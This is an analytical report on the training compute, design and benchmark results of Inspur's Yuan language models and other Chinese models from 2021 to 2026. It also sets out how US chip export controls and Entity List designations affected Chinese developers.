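Many other developers made the same mistake as Inspur. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on about 1.4, an estimate based on its compute. Megatron-Turing, at 0.5, had even less text for its size than Yuan 1.0. Until Chinchilla, developers relied on scaling research, including Kaplan and colleagues' work at OpenAI, that favoured putting most of any extra compute into larger models.

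GLM-130B came after that result. Zeng, Liu and colleagues cite the finding that most large models were badly under-trained as their reason for training on as many tokens as possible, and they reached 3.1 per parameter. Without worked examples, their model beat the much larger ERNIE 3.0 Titan by 24% on seven Chinese test sets and by 13% on five others. They had also changed the design and mixed instructions for specific tasks into the training text, so the extra tokens were only part of the reason. But if Epoch AI's figure for Titan is right, GLM-130B used less than a third of Titan's compute.

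### How many runs of this size there were in China

Epoch AI's list includes three Chinese models above 10^23 FLOP from January 2021 to September 2022: Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B. PanGu-α is not on the list, but would be a fourth if the higher token counts given for it are right. The list also has about twenty models from other countries above that threshold, some of them further-trained versions of earlier models. Excluding PanGu-α, the largest Chinese training run before Yuan 1.0 was for Alibaba's PLUG, which used 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP on 128 chips, a seventh of what Yuan 1.0 used.

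That was a large step for China, but companies in much smaller countries had already trained models on a similar scale. In August 2021, the Israeli company AI21 Labs published a model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and in September the South Korean internet company Naver published one trained with 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024, 43 of them developed by organisations in the United States and 19 by organisations in China. They also found that the Chinese share had been growing. It was roughly one in eight in the earlier period and almost one in four by 2024. The two counts don't cover exactly the same models, but it is clear enough that most of China's known runs at this scale came after the controls began. The small number before October 2022 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers lacked the chips for more. Many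 may not have seen a reason to spend so much on a language model until ChatGPT appeared that November.

All these counts depend on what developers chose to publish. Rahman and colleagues searched Chinese-language as well as English-language media and still found 86 further models worldwide that might exceed the threshold, but whose developers had not released enough detail to tell. Some companies may also have trained large models without announcing them. The published Chinese figures could therefore understate what the country's developers were doing, even if each figure is accurate.

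The clusters in the table also cannot be added up to give a national total. PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan both used Ascend chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory, so adding the two would probably count the same hardware twice. The owner of the cluster Inspur used is unknown. The runs do show that in 2021 China had at least two clusters with more than 2,000 modern AI chips each. One almost certainly used Nvidia's A100s. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* emphasises that the other used Chinese chips and Chinese training software throughout.

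## Yuan 2.0 and later models under export controls, 2023 to 2026

The American export controls of October 2022 were just strict enough to cover the A100, the chip that Inspur almost certainly used for Yuan 1.0. The United States tightened the controls a year later. It also added Inspur's parent company to the Entity List in March 2023 and its server business in March 2025. Between those two listings, Inspur published Yuan 2.0 and a training method that runs almost as fast on chips with slow links as on those with fast links.

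### The chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two thresholds at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding both directions together.
- Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more. For 16-bit arithmetic, that means 300 teraFLOP/s.

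The A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its peak of 312 teraFLOP/s gives a score of 4,992, 4% over the threshold. The older V100 scores 2,000. The Bureau issued the rule on 7 October 2022 and said it would normally refuse licences. The provisions on chips took effect on 21 October. The rule also covered transfers within China, but Chinese companies could keep the chips they already owned.

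The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by lowering either one. It chose to slow the links between chips. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported in early November that Chinese sellers were already advertising the resulting chip, the A800. It exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, but did arithmetic as fast as the A100. Nvidia later made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower links, for the same market.

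The Bureau closed this route on 17 October 2023, when it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that link speed would no longer determine whether a chip needed a licence. A chip would need one if it reached either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for performance relative to the chip's size. The new threshold stopped buyers from simply using more, smaller chips. The rule also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule applied to the A100, A800, H100 and H800. The Bureau's announcement gave 16 November as the effective date, while a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *Semiconductor and advanced computing export control rules* (2023), gave 17 November.

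Nvidia then began shipping other chips to China that needed no licence. Its finance chief said the company had received no licences for the restricted chips and expected only a mid-single-digit percentage of its data-centre revenue to come from China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

### Inspur on the Entity List

The chip rules applied to every buyer in China, while the Entity List targets particular companies and covers far more goods. In *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security added Inspur Group, effective 2 March 2023, for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell the group anything subject to US export rules, including some products made abroad with American technology, and the Bureau would normally refuse it.

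That listing named the parent company but not its subsidiaries. They could still buy technology that the parent could not, as the law firm Fredrikson later explained. Inspur's server business was therefore not on the list when it published Yuan 2.0, although the chip rules already applied to it.

On 25 March 2025 the Bureau added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List, five in China and one in Taiwan. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), it said they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use. One was Inspur Electronic Information Industry, whose listed aliases include IEIT Systems. This time the Bureau set a "policy of denial" for licence applications. Goods already in transit could still arrive without a licence until 24 April.

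The listing appears to remain in force. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026) said that newer firmware from the American chipmaker AMD, found in IEIT's server updates, raised questions about the reach of the controls. It would be unlikely to say this if the company had been removed from the list.

Shares in Inspur's listed companies fell after the 2023 decision, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*. Inspur's clearest response was to rename its California business Aivres, which kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). The newspaper used trade records to trace at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology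 that Aivres exported between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which reportedly went to China through Southeast Asia. If the investigation is right, the listings did not cut Inspur's wider business off from Nvidia's best chips. The investigation does not show that Inspur trained its own models on them.

### What was new in Yuan 2.0

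Inspur released Yuan 2.0 in November 2023 in three sizes, with 2.1, 51.8 and 102.6 billion parameters. It published the trained weights and source code, and allowed both research and commercial use.

Wu and colleagues' main design change was to build a preference for nearby tokens into attention. Ordinary attention lacks this preference, so the model has to learn from its training text that neighbouring words usually matter most. Before the modified attention compares the tokens, they pass through two short convolutions in a row. Each convolution is a filter that blends a token's values with those of the token just before it, so after both, a token carries information from the two tokens before it. Neither filter uses later tokens, so the model has no access to the token it is supposed to predict.

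The researchers tested this on small models trained on Inspur's own collection of code. They also tried an existing method that blends in a moving average of all earlier tokens.

| Type of attention | Parameters (million) | Time per step (milliseconds) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160.3 | 577 | 1.251 |
| With moving average | 160.6 | 745 | 1.231 |
| With two short convolutions (used in Yuan 2.0) | 167.4 | 631 | 1.207 |

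The convolutions cut the loss by 3.5% and made each step about 9% slower, while the moving average cut it by only 1.6% and made each step 29% slower. The model with convolutions was also 4% larger, but on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curve that would lower the loss by only about 0.3%. The advantage is less certain to hold for ordinary text or for the largest Yuan 2.0, which has about 600 times as many parameters as the test model.

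The training text changed even more than the design. Yuan 1.0 was trained mostly on web pages. For Yuan 2.0, program code made up 43% of the text, Chinese books and encyclopedias 35%, and mathematical web pages and exercises about 4%. Good Chinese material on programming was scarce, so the researchers had a language model write some. They collected 15,000 technical terms from the dictionary of a Chinese typing program, picked two at random, such as "arrays" and "merge", and prompted the model to write a programming task involving both, along with a Python solution. This produced 4 million examples.

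### Training without fast links

Yuan 1.0 relied on tensor parallelism within each server, which needs fast links. Wu and colleagues calculated that training the largest Yuan 2.0 model this way, as efficiently as Yuan 1.0, would take links of 730 gigabytes per second inside each server. That is more than the A100 offers and nearly twice what the A800 offers. Pipeline and data parallelism would need only 43 gigabytes per second.

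They therefore dropped tensor parallelism. Each chip now had to hold whole layers, so the problem was no longer link speed but memory, which they addressed in three steps.

1. **Uneven pipeline stages.** The first stage of a pipeline starts work on several micro-batches before the first of them comes back for its backward pass, and it has to store something for each. In the researchers' worked case, a model with 24 layers runs in eight stages of three layers. The first stage stores 24 sets of activations and the last only three, and the first needs about 78 gigabytes, close to the limit of the GPU. Dividing the layers as 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 2 cuts the first stage's memory to 56 gigabytes.
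2. **Optimizer parallelism.** The optimizer is the part of the software that adjusts the parameters after each step. It keeps several extra numbers for every parameter, which can take up more memory than the parameters themselves. With this method, the copies of the model divide those numbers among themselves, where otherwise each copy would store them all. A stage then has room for more layers, so the model needs fewer stages.
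3. **Calculating the loss in blocks.** The last stage has to score every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. With Yuan 2.0's vocabulary of 134,953 tokens and sequences of 4,096, that is about 550 million scores per sequence. The system works through them in blocks to avoid holding them all in memory at once.

Wu and colleagues did not discuss how uneven stages slow a pipeline. The pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and a stage with four layers takes about a third longer than one with three. The method makes sense when limited memory would otherwise force the developer to use more stages and more chips.

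The researchers then predicted how long one training step of the 102.6-billion-parameter model would take at different link speeds. They checked their formula against a real GPU cluster and found it accurate to within 1.5%.

| Link speed between chips (gigabytes per second) | 96 chips, old method (seconds) | 96 chips, new method (seconds) | 256 chips, old method (seconds) | 256 chips, new method (seconds) |
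|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 269.57 | 246.00 | 108.21 | 103.53 |
| 200 | 303.00 | 246.08 | 120.75 | 103.63 |
| 100 | 369.85 | 246.18 | 145.82 | 103.77 |

When the link speed drops from 400 to 100 gigabytes per second, the old method takes up to 37% longer and the new one at most 0.23% longer.

The new method saves only 4–9% of the time at the A800's link speed, the fastest in the table. The same figures also give an estimate of how much the American limit on link speed slowed a Chinese developer's training. In the formula, the time for exchanging data within layers is inversely proportional to link speed. Extending the old method's predictions to the A100's 600 gigabytes per second gives about 258 seconds on 96 chips, so moving from the A100 to the A800 would have slowed training by only about 4%. For a model of this kind, the first version of the controls barely reduced the usefulness of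 the chips Nvidia could still sell.

No source shows that Yuan 2.0's training method was a response to the export controls. Wu and colleagues did not mention the controls and wrote only that they wanted good performance where the connections within and between servers were slow. Such performance would also help a server maker whose customers buy cheaper machines or machines with Chinese chips. By the time the paper appeared, link speed no longer determined which chips Nvidia could sell to China.

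### Yuan 2.0 used less compute than Yuan 1.0

The researchers trained the largest Yuan 2.0 on 288 billion tokens. The usual estimate, without recomputation, is:

6 × (102.6 × 10^9) × (288 × 10^9) = 1.77 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 2,050 PetaFLOP/s-days, two-thirds of Yuan 1.0's total. Inspur did not publish token counts for the two smaller models. If it trained them on the same amount of text, training the whole family took about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the same as Yuan 1.0.

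Inspur had moved only partway towards smaller models and more text. Yuan 2.0 had 2.8 training tokens per parameter, four times as many as Yuan 1.0 but far below the 20 that DeepMind's work on Chinchilla suggested. Wu and colleagues put more weight on research showing that small models trained on high-quality text could match larger ones.

The Yuan 2.0 paper names neither the chip nor the size of the cluster. Its table gives predictions for 96 and 256 chips, but these do not show how many Inspur used. The memory limit in the predictions, just above 78 gigabytes, points to a GPU with 80 gigabytes, such as the A100, A800 or H800. If each micro-batch held one sequence, the predicted times also imply a speed of about 187 teraFLOP/s per chip during calculation. That is 60% of the peak of an A100 or A800, close to the 55% that Inspur estimated for a single GPU on Yuan 1.0, but under 20% of the peak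 of an H800. The A100 or A800 therefore fits best, though the evidence is much weaker than for Yuan 1.0, where the researchers measured the step time of the actual run.

With the same settings, each step covers about 4.7 million tokens, so training on 288 billion tokens takes about 61,000 steps. At the predicted speeds, that would take roughly 73 days on 256 chips or 174 days on 96. Yuan 1.0's cluster of 2,128 GPUs could have done it in just over nine days. Inspur could therefore have trained Yuan 2.0 on a small cluster, but nothing it published shows whether it did or whether a shortage of chips kept the run small.

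Other Chinese developers were training on a much larger scale. In the same month, Alibaba released Qwen-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. That comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times as much as the largest Yuan 2.0 model. Inspur's smaller run therefore does not show that Chinese training compute generally declined after the first year of controls.

### Results in 2023

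Inspur emphasised two tests. HumanEval has 164 short Python programming problems, and GSM8K has multi-step school mathematics problems. The researchers used GPT-4 to translate both tests into Chinese and to reword the HumanEval questions in a more general form.

| Model | HumanEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan 2.0, 2.1 billion parameters | 54.9 | 66.6 |
| Yuan 2.0, 51.8 billion | 66.5 | 76.3 |
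| Yuan 2.0, 102.6 billion | 67.1 | 76.6 |
| ChatGPT, same Chinese questions | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4, published scores | 86.6 | 92.0 |

The fairest comparison is with ChatGPT, the only other model that answered the same questions as Yuan 2.0. The two differed by a single problem on HumanEval, but Yuan 2.0 was clearly ahead on GSM8K. The Chinese wording of the questions may have helped Yuan 2.0, since Inspur had fine-tuned it on large numbers of coding and math exercises in Chinese.

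Yuan 2.0 scored higher when it could make several attempts. For programming problems, it wrote its own tests and used them to choose among its answers, which raised its HumanEval score to 77.4%. A similar method raised its GSM8K score to 86.2%. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the largest model answered 38.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without such methods, compared with 36.5% for ChatGPT and 47% for GPT-4. It answered only 13.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions correctly.

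Doubling Yuan 2.0 from 51.8 to 102.6 billion parameters let it solve one more HumanEval problem and about four more of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. Yuan 1.0's size had also helped it little on tasks when it was given no worked examples.

### Smaller models after 2023, and Chinese compute in 2026

Inspur's next model started from the smallest Yuan 2.0. *Yuan 2.0-M32* (2024) describes a mixture of experts in which 32 sub-networks, the experts, replace part of every layer and a router sends each token to two of them. A conventional router scores each expert separately. Inspur's "attention router" also accounts for how the experts relate to one another, but this lowered the loss by only 0.4% in a test with eight experts, while going from eight experts to 32 lowered it by 3.6%.

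The model has 40 billion parameters but uses only 3.7 billion for each token. Inspur trained it on 2 trillion tokens, seven times as many as the largest Yuan 2.0, which gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is a quarter of the compute used for the largest Yuan 2.0 model and a sixth of the compute used for Yuan 1.0. Three years after presenting what it called the world's largest language model, Inspur was competing on efficiency. It continued the series with *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), an open model for business use that handles text and images.

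China's largest computing sites are now far larger than any in the Yuan papers, but still small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the United States introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve these companies. The rule took effect three days later according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a delay of 90 days.
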